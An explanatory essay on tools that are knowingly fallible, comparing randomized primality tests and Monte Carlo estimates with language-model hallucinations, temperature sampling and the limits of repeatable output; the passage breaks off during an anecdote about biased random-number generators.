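# When Society Accepts Tools That Are Sometimes Wrong by Design

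## What it means for a tool to be wrong by design

People rely on many tools that sometimes give wrong answers even when they work as intended. Encryption software depends on large prime numbers, and the usual test for finding them can, very rarely, accept a number that is not prime. Engineers estimate quantities by random simulation, doctors screen people who seem healthy with tests that miss some cases of disease, and forecasters announce a chance of rain on days that stay dry.

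A tool is *wrong by design* when its makers knowingly allow some wrong answers in return for speed, low cost or the ability to answer at all. Computer scientists have long treated this as an ordinary trade-off. *Probabilistic Algorithms for Speedup* (Feigenbaum and Lagarias, 1992) surveys programs that make random choices as they run. Such programs can solve certain problems faster than the best known methods that make no random choices, but they occasionally either take a very long time or give a wrong answer. A designer who wants to avoid both can build a program that sometimes returns no answer but is right whenever it returns one.

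Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also sometimes produce wrong answers, and their makers release them knowing this. Whether they belong in the same category as primality tests and weather forecasts depends on what made those older tools' errors acceptable.

### Allowed errors, faults and misuse

Suppose a blood test measures a substance and flags everyone above a cut-off. Some healthy people naturally carry a lot of the substance and some sick people carry little, so any cut-off misclassifies a few people. The makers know this when they choose the cut-off, so the design allows these errors. If a laboratory uses a spoiled batch of chemicals, the wrong results come from a fault. If a doctor gives the test to newborns when the makers had only tried it on adults, that is misuse, even though the test has no fault.

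The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Engineers can repair a fault, and better instructions can reduce misuse. An allowed error remains however careful everyone is, and the makers can only trade it for another drawback, such as a slower or more expensive test. Makers can also announce this kind of error in advance. These categories can overlap. A maker who knows that half of all buyers will misread the result, and sells the test unchanged, has arguably made the misreading part of the design.

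### One-sided and two-sided error

Many tools answer a yes-or-no question. A *false positive* is a "yes" where the truth is "no", and a *false negative* is a "no" where the truth is "yes". A tool that can make both mistakes has *two-sided error*. A tool has *one-sided error* when one of its two possible answers is never wrong.

A method that Feigenbaum and Lagarias describe shows why one-sided error is very useful. Two people each hold a very long number and want to know whether the numbers are equal without sending all the digits. One of them picks a prime at random, divides their number by it, and sends only the prime and the remainder. The other divides by the same prime and compares remainders. If the remainders differ, the numbers certainly differ, but if they match, the numbers are only probably equal, because an unlucky choice of prime can give different numbers the same remainder.

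Suppose the two numbers are 1,000 and 1,030. Dividing them by 7 leaves remainders of 6 and 1, which proves they are different. Dividing them by 5 leaves 0 both times, so the method wrongly reports a match. The method fails only when the chosen prime divides the difference between the numbers, which here is 30, and the only primes that divide 30 are 2, 3 and 5. A random choice among the 25 primes below 100 therefore gives the wrong answer 12% of the time, and a larger pool of primes would lower that rate. The two people know all this beforehand, including that only a reported match can be wrong.

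The accepted tools err in quite different ways:

- A randomized primality test answers whether a large whole number is prime, which people who make keys for the RSA encryption system need to establish. Its error is one-sided: according to University of Waterloo's *Randomized Computation*, a set of course notes, one round of the common Miller–Rabin test never rejects a prime and wrongly accepts an odd non-prime at most a quarter of the time. The gain is speed.
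- A Monte Carlo estimate answers "how much?" or "how likely?" by averaging many random trials. The result misses the true value by some amount, usually a small one. In return, people get usable numbers for problems too tangled to calculate exactly.
- A medical screening test looks for signs of disease in people who feel well. Its error is two-sided, since it alarms some healthy people and reassures some sick ones. Allowing this makes it possible to examine a whole population cheaply.
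- A weather forecast gives a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. One dry day does not prove it wrong; only a long run of forecasts can show whether the percentages are honest. What people gain is an answer before the weather arrives.

### How a language model produces text

A *language model* is a program trained on text that writes by repeatedly choosing a next word or word fragment, called a *token*, from probabilities it computes. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case: a customer has written to a shop about a refund, and the model's next token will decide what the support system does. Their toy vocabulary has four tokens, where a real one has tens or hundreds of thousands. The model first gives every token a raw score $z$, which depends on all the text so far. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

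$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The operator sets the number $T$, called the *temperature*. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the tokens.

| Next token | Score | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
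| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. At a temperature of 1, roughly one customer in fifty would have the request denied by chance.

The probabilities concern which token comes next, so a value of 0.637 for "look up the order" does not mean there is a 63.7% chance that looking up the order is the right thing to do. No step of the procedure checks the finished sentence against the world. The procedure tends to produce sentences that training has made probable, which are often true but sometimes false.

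A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement produced by a language model, which is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). Hallucinations are only one kind of error. A misspelt word is also an error, but it misinforms nobody. The research paper behind the article, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), opens with a demonstration. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

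Kalai and colleagues argue mathematically that the usual training objective would lead language models to make errors even if every training sentence were true. A model can learn spelling from examples because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. A model that has not learned a particular birthday therefore cannot work it out, and a wrong date looks just as plausible as the right one.

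Researchers describe the status of these errors differently. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, calls hallucinations structurally inevitable, while OpenAI denies that they are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and nobody would want it. What the makers control is how readily a model answers, and the effect can be large. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined 1% of the time, with 24% right answers and 75% wrong ones. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time, with 22% right and 26% wrong. The newer model had about two thirds fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. (The two models differ in other ways too, so not all of the improvement need come from declining.)

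Language models are wrong by design in at least a loose sense, because their makers accept some false answers in order to get more answers. But the makers mostly learn a model's error rate afterwards, by testing it, whereas someone who sets up a primality test can work out in advance how rare its errors will be and choose to make them rarer. It is also harder to tell whether a language model's individual mistakes are faults or expected errors. Shao recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI-written search summaries presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. That could be called a fault in how the system picks its sources, or an error to be expected from any system that writes from whatever it finds on the web, and it is not obvious who would decide which.

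### Why repeatable output can still be wrong

A language model draws its words at random, but not all of its errors come from the draw. The operator can switch off the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which in practice makes the program always take the most probable token. In the refund example, the system would then look up the order every time. However, if the most probable continuation is false, the program will produce the same falsehood every time.

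Even making a language model's output repeatable takes some work. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He requested a text about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different versions. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which numbers are added, which changes the rounding. Replacing the routines responsible made all 1,000 texts identical. Both birthplaces were correct, since Queens is part of New York City, so the fix made the output uniform without changing its accuracy.

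*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) measured repeatability and correctness separately. Riasat gave three models a table of gene measurements and asked them to pick out genes by stated statistical rules, ten times per task, then compared their picks with those of a standard statistics program. The score was the number of genes two lists share divided by the number that appear in either, so 1 means identical lists and 0 means no overlap. On a task with borderline cases, all three models scored 1.00 for agreement across their own runs. Their agreement with the statistics program was 1.00 for Gemini 3, 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. In another task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table, and the invented names recurred from run to run.

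This is one dataset, and Claude scored zero even on the simplest task, which suggests some basic failure in handling the table more than poor statistical judgement. The result still shows that a model can be perfectly repeatable without being accurate, since one perfectly repeatable model had a perfect score and another had a dismal one.

On the evidence so far, switching off the draw by setting the temperature to zero hardly makes errors rarer, so most of the error comes from the probabilities rather than the draw. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on multiple-choice problems and found no significant difference between temperatures of 0 and 1. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) repeats the comparison with four much newer models and 1,094 questions, and the share of questions with complete recall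 changed by less than half a percentage point. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 openly downloadable models on questions about supplied documents. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of 90 configurations, yet in 53% of them some higher temperature led to fewer invented answers.

Agreement between runs is some evidence of correctness if the runs were free to differ. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of models on multi-step tasks. When a model approached a task in nearly the same way each time, it was right in 82–87% of cases, compared with 41–65% when its behaviour varied a lot. On hard tasks, consistency was not a sign of correctness. Of 61 cases of consistent behaviour, 52 were marked wrong, and about 70% of those were real mistakes rather than quirks of the marking. Tasks counted as hard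 if models usually failed them, so a high share of failures was to be expected. Agreement produced by turning off random sampling is not evidence of correctness, because it would appear whether the answer was right or wrong.

The same holds for the older tools. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats exactly if the user starts its random-number generator from the same point, as Hydari and Iqbal note, but users don't take the second result as confirmation of the first.

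### Use and acceptance

*Acceptance* here means a community's settled permission to act on a tool's output in decisions that matter. Use is only what people do. Shao cites a 2025 survey in which at least 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to look for information. Another survey Shao cites found that 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features but only 64% realised it, and people can hardly have given permission for something they did not know they were doing.

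One sign that society accepts a tool's errors is that people don't blame users for trusting it. If a doctor orders the recommended screening test, reads it correctly and misses a disease that the test is known to miss sometimes, colleagues will normally regret the outcome but not blame the doctor. Someone who copies a chatbot's false statement into a report usually is blamed. Acceptance also depends on what the tool is used for. A hospital might let its staff use a language model to draft letters but not to choose doses, and Shao similarly observes that tolerance for error varies by field.

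Four properties might explain why communities allowed the older tools to be wrong sometimes. One is a known error rate, meaning that somebody has proved or measured how often the answers are wrong. Another is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. Errors may also be *independent*, meaning that one wrong answer does not make another more likely, so repeating a test helps. Finally, answers may be easy to recheck, so that a wrong one does little harm before someone catches it.

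For now, these properties are only candidate explanations for why people accept such tools. The older tools were all accepted, and they could share a property that did not cause their acceptance. Habit, the law on who pays for mistakes, or the lack of anything better may have mattered more. A fair test has to include accepted tools that lack these properties and rejected tools that have them.

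## Randomized primality tests and bounds that hold for every input

RSA encryption uses two large secret primes. Whoever sets up a key multiplies them and publishes the product, and the key is safe only as long as nobody can recover the primes from the product. Current practice is to use primes of at least 1,024 bits, or about 300 decimal digits.

The usual way to find a large prime is to draw a random odd number of the right size, test it, and draw again if it is not prime. The prime number theorem implies that near a large number $n$, about one whole number in $\ln n$ is prime. At 1,024 bits that is about one in 710, or one odd number in 355, since large even numbers are never prime. A program may therefore have to examine hundreds of candidates for each prime, so it needs a quick test. Trying every divisor up to the square root would take around $10^{154}$ divisions for a single candidate.

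### How the Miller–Rabin test works

The quick tests rest on Fermat's little theorem. If $n$ is prime and $a$ is any whole number from 1 to $n-1$, then $a^{n-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. To test $n$, a computer picks a value of $a$, called the *base*, and calculates this remainder. A remainder other than 1 proves that $n$ is *composite*, meaning that it is a product of smaller numbers, but does not reveal which ones. The calculation is quick even when the power is huge, because the computer uses repeated squaring and keeps only the remainder at each step.

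Some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, leave a remainder of 1 for every base that shares no factor with them. There are infinitely many, and the smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. When the factors of a Carmichael number are large, almost every base gives the wrong answer, so repeating Fermat's test helps little.

The Miller–Rabin test, named after Gary Miller and Michael Rabin, adds a second check. If $n$ is prime, 1 and $n-1$ are the only positive whole numbers below $n$ whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. This is because $x^2-1$ equals $(x-1)(x+1)$, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. An odd number with two or more different prime factors has other square roots of 1. For example, 221 is 13 × 17, and 118 squared is 13,924, which is 63 × 221 + 1.

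One round of the test goes like this:

1. Write $n-1$ as $2^s d$, with $d$ odd.
2. Pick a random base $a$ from 2 to $n-2$.
3. Compute the remainder of $a^d$ on division by $n$. If it is 1 or $n-1$, the number passes.
4. Otherwise square the remainder up to $s-1$ times, reducing it each time. If $n-1$ turns up, the number passes.
5. If $n-1$ never turns up, the number is composite, and the base is a *witness* to that.

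A prime $n$ always passes because repeated squaring must reach 1, and the value just before the first 1 must be $n-1$.

For 221, $n-1$ is 220, which is $2^2 \times 55$. The test therefore computes the 55th power of the base and, if necessary, squares it once.

| Base | Remainder of $a^{55}$ | Remainder of $a^{110}$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 174 | 47 | 220 | passes, wrongly |
| 137 | 188 | 205 | composite, correctly |

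Only four of the 218 bases from 2 to 219 (21, 47, 174 and 200) cause the test to wrongly report 221 as probably prime, so a base chosen at random from that range gives the wrong answer less than 2% of the time.

### A bound for each number separately

Rabin (1980) proved in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* that for every composite number $n$ above 4, at least three quarters of the bases from 1 to $n-1$ are witnesses.

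The proof relies on a random base behaving independently with respect to each prime factor of $n$. In the simplest case for a Carmichael number with three prime factors, a certain power of the base leaves a remainder of +1 or −1 when divided by each factor, and each sign comes up equally often. The number can pass only if all three signs agree, which happens in two of the eight combinations, or a quarter of the time. With two prime factors the signs agree half the time, but a product of two different primes is never a Carmichael number, so at least half of the bases already fail Fermat's condition. That again leaves at most a quarter. Some numbers come very close to this limit, such as Rabin's example of 652,969,351, for which 75.13% of bases are witnesses.

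If one random base misses a composite number with probability at most 1/4, then $k$ bases drawn independently all miss it with probability at most $4^{-k}$. This is an *error bound*, a proved upper limit on the probability of a wrong answer. Ten bases bring it below one in a million. Rabin suggests 30, which bring it below one in a billion billion, and remarks that this seems small compared with the frequency of machine errors in practical computing.

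One witness proves that a number is composite, even if the number passes the test with 99 other bases. Because the test's error is one-sided, meaning that it never labels a prime composite, repeating it can remove mistakes but not add them.

The bound also does not depend on which numbers people test. Brent (1994) points out in *Uses of Randomness in Computation* that the randomness is in the algorithm. The probability of error is taken over the test's random choice of bases, with the number held fixed. A composite number that passes once will very probably fail if someone tests it again with new random bases. Rabin concludes that "there are no n's on which the algorithm behaves poorly". Fermat's test lacks this property because it misjudges some Carmichael numbers nearly every time.

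A language model is closer to Fermat's test in this respect. No theorem limits its probability of error on each question, and it can give the same false answer run after run. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if it matches, in meaning, all 15 further answers that the model gives to the same question with random sampling on. The model's low average error rate does little to help someone who asks that question. A single differing answer also doesn't prove the others wrong, whereas a single witness proves that a number is composite.

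### Worst-case and average-case error

The chance that a composite number passes $k$ rounds is at most $4^{-k}$. The chance that a number which passed is composite also depends on how common primes are among the numbers tested, and it can be much larger than $4^{-k}$ when primes are rare.

Suppose a program draws 355,000 random odd numbers of 1,024 bits. About 1,000 of them are prime, and these all pass the test. If each of the other 354,000 had the highest chance of passing that the theorem allows, which is one in four per round, about 88,500 would pass one round. Nearly 99% of the numbers that passed would then be composite, although the error bound for one round is 25%. After ten rounds, the numbers that passed would include about one composite for every 3,000 primes, although the error bound for ten rounds is about one in a million.

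Rabin was blunter and called this reading nonsensical, because a given number is either prime or not. He took a bound of $2^{-100}$ (from 50 rounds) to mean that $2^{100}$ uses of the test should produce at most about one wrong answer. His view seems right when the number is simply given. But if a key maker has drawn the number at random, it makes sense to ask how often drawing and testing together yield a composite number.

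The answer turns out to be far better than the calculation above suggests, because very deceptive numbers are scarce. In Rabin's own runs the first or second base always exposed a composite number. Ivan Damgård, Peter Landrock and Carl Pomerance proved in 1993 that this was no accident. Let $P$ be the probability that a random odd number of $b$ bits is composite, given that it has passed $t$ rounds. In the form that Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018), in *Prime and Prejudice*, quote, the result is

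$$P < b^{3/2}\,2^{t}\,t^{-1/2}\,4^{\,2-\sqrt{tb}}$$

for numbers of at least 21 bits and for $t$ from 3 to $b/9$. With 1,024 bits and four rounds, the right-hand side is $2^{15} \times 2^{4} \times 2^{-1} \times 2^{-124}$, which is $2^{-106}$, or about one in $10^{32}$. The *worst-case* bound for the same four rounds is 1/256.

Both figures are correct. The average-case bound of $2^{-106}$ applies to numbers drawn at random, while the worst-case bound of 1/256 applies to any composite number, including one chosen to fool the test. The average-case bound requires fewer rounds as the random numbers get larger, but the worst-case bound does not improve with size.

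### When someone else chooses the number

The primes in RSA keys are drawn at random, but some other systems use primes chosen by someone else. In the Diffie–Hellman method, two devices use a shared large prime to agree on a secret over a line that others can read. A server or a published standard often supplies this prime. If the number is actually composite and has suitable factors, whoever planted it can recover the secret and read the traffic.

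Albrecht and colleagues mention the messaging service Telegram, whose server sends such numbers to its users' devices. They also discuss socat, a data transfer program popular with security professionals. Its developers announced that the number built into it was not prime, and that they could not rule out a trapdoor because nobody knew how the number had been chosen.

The researchers then attacked the primality tests in widely used software libraries with composite numbers designed to pass them. The table gives four of their results, where $t$ is the number of rounds the user asks for.

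| Library | Documented error probability | Error the researchers achieved | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | below $2^{-80}$ | 1/16 | only two rounds for 2,048-bit numbers |
| GNU GMP | $4^{-t}$ | 100% for up to 15 rounds | same bases every time for a given number |
| Mini-GMP | $4^{-t}$ | 100% for up to 101 rounds | bases from a fixed formula |
| LibTomCrypt | $4^{-t}$ | 100% for any number of rounds | bases from a fixed list |

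OpenSSL correctly chose its bases at random, but it took the number of rounds from the average-case bound, which is suitable for generating keys but not for checking numbers supplied by someone else. The researchers used products of the form $(2x+1)(4x+1)$, where $x$ is odd and both factors are prime. With $x=3$ this gives 7 × 13 = 91, which passes for 18 of the 90 bases from 1 to 90. For large numbers of this form the share approaches a quarter, the most that Rabin's theorem permits, so two rounds accept such a number about one time in 16. If the victim's software silently rejects numbers that fail, an attacker can keep sending new ones until one passes.

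GNU GMP broke the other condition, that the bases be random. It started its random-number generator from the same state for every test, so a given number was always tested against the same bases. Running the test again repeated the first answer, and an attacker could work out in advance which composite numbers would pass. The researchers built a 1,024-bit composite number that passed the recommended minimum of 15 rounds every time. Rabin's test was designed to rule out numbers that it reliably misjudges, but the theorem didn't apply to GMP's version because the bases weren't random.

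After the researchers' warning, WolfSSL switched to pseudorandom bases and Botan increased its rounds, but GNU GMP and Mini-GMP did not change. OpenSSL's defaults also remained weak against numbers chosen to fool the test, though its Diffie–Hellman check was safe from this attack because it requires both $p$ and $(p-1)/2$ to be prime. People kept using these libraries, which suggests that a tool can remain accepted in practice even after researchers show that its documented error bound does not hold for every input. That may be reasonable for users who only generate their own keys, but it is less so for anyone who relies on the documentation to check someone else's number.

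Albrecht and colleagues recommended a different test, Baillie–PSW, which combines one Miller–Rabin round in base 2 with a Lucas test. No composite number below $2^{64}$ passes it, and nobody has found a larger one that does. But nobody has proved that none exist, and Pomerance has given an informal argument that infinitely many do. So for numbers that an adversary may have chosen, the experts recommended relying on a test with no known failures, although enough Miller–Rabin rounds with truly random bases would have given a proven bound on the chance of error. Massimo and Paterson, in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, later put part of the blame on complicated software interfaces and documentation that does not clearly state how reliable the tests are. They proposed a test that takes only the number as input and has a guarantee that holds for every number.

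The current US standard for digital signatures, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2023, deals with both weaknesses. It requires each round to use a new base from an approved random generator. For generating 1,024-bit primes, it requires at least four rounds for a target error probability of $2^{-100}$ and five for $2^{-112}$. NIST also warns readers not to confuse the probability that a composite number survives the test with the probability that a surviving number is composite. People generating primes should usually care about the second probability, while people checking a prime from someone else may care more about the first. For those checking, the worst-case bound applies, so reaching $2^{-100}$ takes 50 rounds.

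NIST also notes that if a composite number is mistaken for a prime during RSA key generation, only one user is affected, and the problem is soon discovered because that user's signatures will almost certainly fail to verify. A small chance of error is therefore tolerable partly because an error does little damage.

### Certainty is available, and hardly anyone uses it

People use fallible primality tests even though infallible ones exist. Trial division never errs, but it is far too slow for large numbers. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found an exact test, known by their initials as AKS, whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits.

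AKS replaces the numbers in Fermat's theorem with polynomials. Expanding $(x+1)^3$ gives $x^3+3x^2+3x+1$, and both middle coefficients are multiples of 3. Expanding $(x+1)^4$ gives $x^4+4x^3+6x^2+4x+1$, and 6 is not a multiple of 4. In general, the middle coefficients of $(x+1)^n$ are all multiples of $n$ exactly when $n$ is prime, so there is no polynomial equivalent of a Carmichael number. The full expansion has $n+1$ terms, too many to write down when $n$ is large. AKS therefore treats $x^r$ as 1 for a suitable small $r$, which leaves only $r$ coefficients. Checking a modest number of these shortened expansions is provably enough.

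Brent (2010) reports in *Uncertainty can be Better than Certainty* that Miller–Rabin took less than a second to test a 1,024-bit number on a 1 GHz computer, while AKS, even with later improvements, would have taken more than 800 years. He adds that a long computation runs a significant risk of a hardware error, so even a method that is error-free in theory can give a wrong answer in practice. He would have more confidence in a cryptosystem with large primes from Miller–Rabin than in one with the necessarily smaller primes that AKS can handle.

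Elliptic curve primality proving was another exact option besides AKS, and Brent timed it at about 23 seconds. It also makes random choices, but they affect only its running time, and its answer is always right. That wait is a nuisance for a program that makes many keys, but tolerable for one that makes a single key to last for years. So speed explains why nobody uses AKS, but it does not fully explain why people settle for a probable prime when they could wait half a minute for a proved one, and the size of the remaining error must be part of the reason.

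A third exact method is older than AKS and much simpler. Miller's original test used no randomness. It ran the steps above on every base up to a certain limit, and it was valid only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. This hypothesis concerns the Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are spread among numbers with different remainders. The bases that fail to expose a composite number all lie in a set that is closed under multiplication and leaves out some possible bases. If the hypothesis holds, no such set can contain every suitable base up to a fairly low limit, so at least one base within that limit must be a witness. The known limit is $2(\ln n)^2$, and PrimePages' *Miller's test* credits the constant 2 to Eric Bach. For 221 the limit is 58, and base 2 is already a witness.

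In 1994 Brent asked who believed in the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis with as much certainty as the randomized test provides. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records the computer checks that confirmed the proof. Miller's test is therefore now an exact primality test that relies on no unproved assumption.

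Miller's test is also much faster than AKS. With fast multiplication, its running time grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of digits, compared with the sixth for the improved AKS. But it is still slow compared with testing random bases. For a 1,024-bit number, $\ln n$ is about 710, so the limit is about a million bases. Testing only the prime bases is enough, which leaves about 79,000. Fifty random bases already give a worst-case error bound of $2^{-100}$, and removing the remaining doubt with Miller's test would take about 1,600 times as much work, even with prime bases alone.

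Cryptographers have shown no sign of wanting to give up randomized tests. Sophie Schmieg writes in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) that the short answer to what the proof means for the field is "nothing at all". The US standard has long offered a procedure for constructing numbers that are certain to be prime, but the RSA key generator in the programming language Go follows the standard's method for probable primes.

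## Monte Carlo estimates and the errors their error bars miss

Unlike the Miller–Rabin test, which uses random choices to answer a yes-or-no question, the *Monte Carlo method* estimates a quantity by averaging many random trials. Its users therefore need to know how far off the average is likely to be.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam thought of the Monte Carlo method in 1946 at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. John von Neumann, Robert Richtmyer and Nicholas Metropolis then developed it. It was first used to calculate the paths of neutrons for the hydrogen bomb, according to *Hitting the Jackpot* (Summerscales, 2023). A neutron moving through a material may bounce off a nucleus or split it and release more neutrons, and the equations for the whole population are extremely hard to solve. A computer can instead follow one imaginary neutron at a time, pick each event at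 random with the right probability, and count what happens to thousands of them.

Metropolis and Ulam explained the idea with solitaire in *The Monte Carlo Method* (1949). The chance of winning a form of solitaire that involves no skill is hopeless to calculate, but anyone can estimate it by dealing many games and counting the wins. They also considered how to find the volume of an irregular region inside a twenty-dimensional cube. Dividing each side into ten parts gives a grid of $10^{20}$ points, far too many to check, so they proposed picking about 10,000 points at random and counting how many fall inside the region. This should give the volume to within a few per cent. They added that such an estimate lies within given limits "with great probability" but never with certainty.

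### The error of an average

A common demonstration of the method estimates π. A quarter circle of radius 1, drawn around one corner of a square with sides of length 1, covers π/4 of the square, or about 78.5%. If a computer picks points at random in the square, four times the share that land inside the quarter circle is an estimate of π.

Put another way, each point scores 4 if it lands inside and 0 if it lands outside, and the estimate is the average score. The typical error of that average follows in four steps:

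1. A point's *deviation* is its score minus π, which is about 0.86 for a point inside and −3.14 for a point outside. Deviations average to zero in the long run, and their squares average to π(4 − π), or about 2.70. The square root of that, 1.64, is the *standard deviation* σ, the typical size of one deviation.
2. If two scores have deviations $d_1$ and $d_2$, the squared deviation of their total is $d_1^2 + d_2^2 + 2d_1d_2$. When the points are independent, the product $d_1d_2$ averages to zero, which leaves an average of $2\sigma^2$.
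3. In the same way, the squared deviation of the total of $N$ scores averages $N\sigma^2$, so the total is typically off by $\sigma\sqrt{N}$.
4. The estimate is the total divided by $N$, so it is typically off by $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$.

This last quantity is the *standard error*, which researchers often draw on a graph as an error bar. With 10,000 points it is 1.64/100, or about 0.016. Each further decimal digit requires a standard error ten times smaller, and so a hundred times as many points. A million points give 0.0016, and 100 million give 0.00016. The method is therefore a very poor way to calculate π, but it suits problems like the twenty-dimensional volume much better, because the number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. If the region fills a tenth of the cube, 10,000 points give its volume with a standard error of 3%, whatever its shape.

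### An error bar from the same run

The calculation above used the true value of π to find σ, but a user can estimate σ from the scores. If 7,900 of 10,000 points land inside, the estimate is 3.16 and the standard deviation of the scores is $4\sqrt{0.79 \times 0.21}$, or 1.63, which again gives a standard error of 0.016. With this many independent points, the estimate falls within two standard errors of the long-run average about 95% of the time, so the user can report 3.16 ± 0.03.

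A Monte Carlo user can estimate the likely sampling error without an outside test, because the run that produces the answer also shows how much the individual trials vary. Few other fallible tools allow this. To measure how often a language model is wrong, for example, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. The Monte Carlo error estimate fails when a run is too short to contain the events that matter. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in each trial, 99% of runs with 10,000 trials will not include it, and in those runs both the estimated probability and its standard error will be zero.

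The theory took time to catch up with the practice. Researchers had already carried out several such calculations when Metropolis and Ulam wrote that, for chains of events like the neutron histories, it seemed "very difficult" to estimate precisely the probability of an error due to the finite sample.

Many researchers still leave out the Monte Carlo error, even though the formulas for it are now standard. Statisticians often use Monte Carlo simulation to test their own methods. They generate artificial data with a known right answer, apply a method to it, and repeat this many times to see how well the method does. In 2007, *Biometrics*, *Biometrika* and the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published 323 articles with such simulation results, and only 8 gave the Monte Carlo error. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019)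 reviewed 100 such articles from the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine*, and 93 did not mention it. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 articles from 2021 and 2022 and found that many still left it out.

Leaving out the Monte Carlo standard error can mislead readers. *How to check a simulation study* describes a simulation in which a method that should have had no systematic error appeared to be off by 0.094. The simulation had used only 100 repetitions, and the standard error was 0.049, so the result was compatible with no systematic error. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) counts this omission as a questionable research practice because it lets authors present random differences between methods as real ones.

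The editors of these journals understood standard errors better than almost anyone, yet they published results without them. This is some evidence against the idea that people accept a tool because its users state how large its errors are. But readers can often work out the error themselves, and that may be enough for them to accept the tool. With $N$ repetitions, the standard error of a percentage is at most $50/\sqrt{N}$ percentage points, so 1,000 repetitions, a common number in the articles that Morris and colleagues reviewed, keep it below 1.6 points.

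### When each draw depends on the last

The standard error was derived for independent draws, which many simulations cannot produce. Physicists studying magnets often use the *Ising model*, a grid of atoms that each point up or down, where neighbours pointing the same way have lower energy. Even a 16 × 16 grid has $2^{256}$ possible arrangements. Physicists therefore use *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, in which a computer starts with one arrangement and keeps changing it at random, following rules that make each arrangement appear as often as it should in the long run.

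Each arrangement resembles the one before it. If one has too high an energy, the next probably does too, so the product $d_1d_2$ no longer averages to zero and the errors cancel more slowly. *Analysis of Random Number Generators Using Monte Carlo Simulation* (Coddington, 1993) gives the corrected standard error as $\sqrt{2\tau\sigma^2/N}$. The *autocorrelation time* τ measures how long the arrangements stay alike and equals ½ for independent draws. For one efficient method, τ is 2.6 on a 16 × 16 grid and 8.2 on a 128 × 128 grid, so the simple formula would give error bars about 2.3 and 4 times too small.

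Researchers can correct for the correlation between samples using the same run. They divide the run into blocks much longer than the autocorrelation time τ, average each block, and calculate the standard error from the block averages, which are nearly independent. But Flegal, Haran and Jones (2008), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, note that published results from Markov chains rarely include any measure of accuracy.

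### Sampling error and bias

The standard error measures *sampling error*, which comes from using a limited number of random trials and shrinks as the run gets longer. *Bias* is an error that stays the same however often someone repeats the estimate.

If a programmer estimating π types 0.99 for the radius instead of 1, the average score settles at 3.079, which is 0.063 too low.

| Points | Standard error | Bias | Bias in standard errors |
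|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.063 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.063 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0017 | 0.063 | 37 |

With 100 points the mistake hardly matters, because the sampling error is larger. With a million points the user would report about 3.079 ± 0.003, which looks precise but excludes the true value. Morris and colleagues describe the same effect in biased statistical methods, whose confidence intervals "zero-in on the wrong value" as the amount of data grows.

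### Random numbers that were not random enough

Computers usually make "random" numbers with a fixed formula that calculates each number from earlier ones. A hidden pattern in these numbers can bias a simulation even if the rest of the program is correct.

In the early 1990s Alan Ferrenberg, a physicist at the University of Georgia, planned to simulate the three-dimensional Ising model using the Wolff algorithm, which flips whole clusters of atoms at once, and a new, well-regarded random number generator. Science News' *The Bias of Random-Number Generators* recounts that he first tried the combination on the two-dimensional model, whose exact answer is known, and got the wrong result. He got much closer to the exact answer with an older generator that had known defects.

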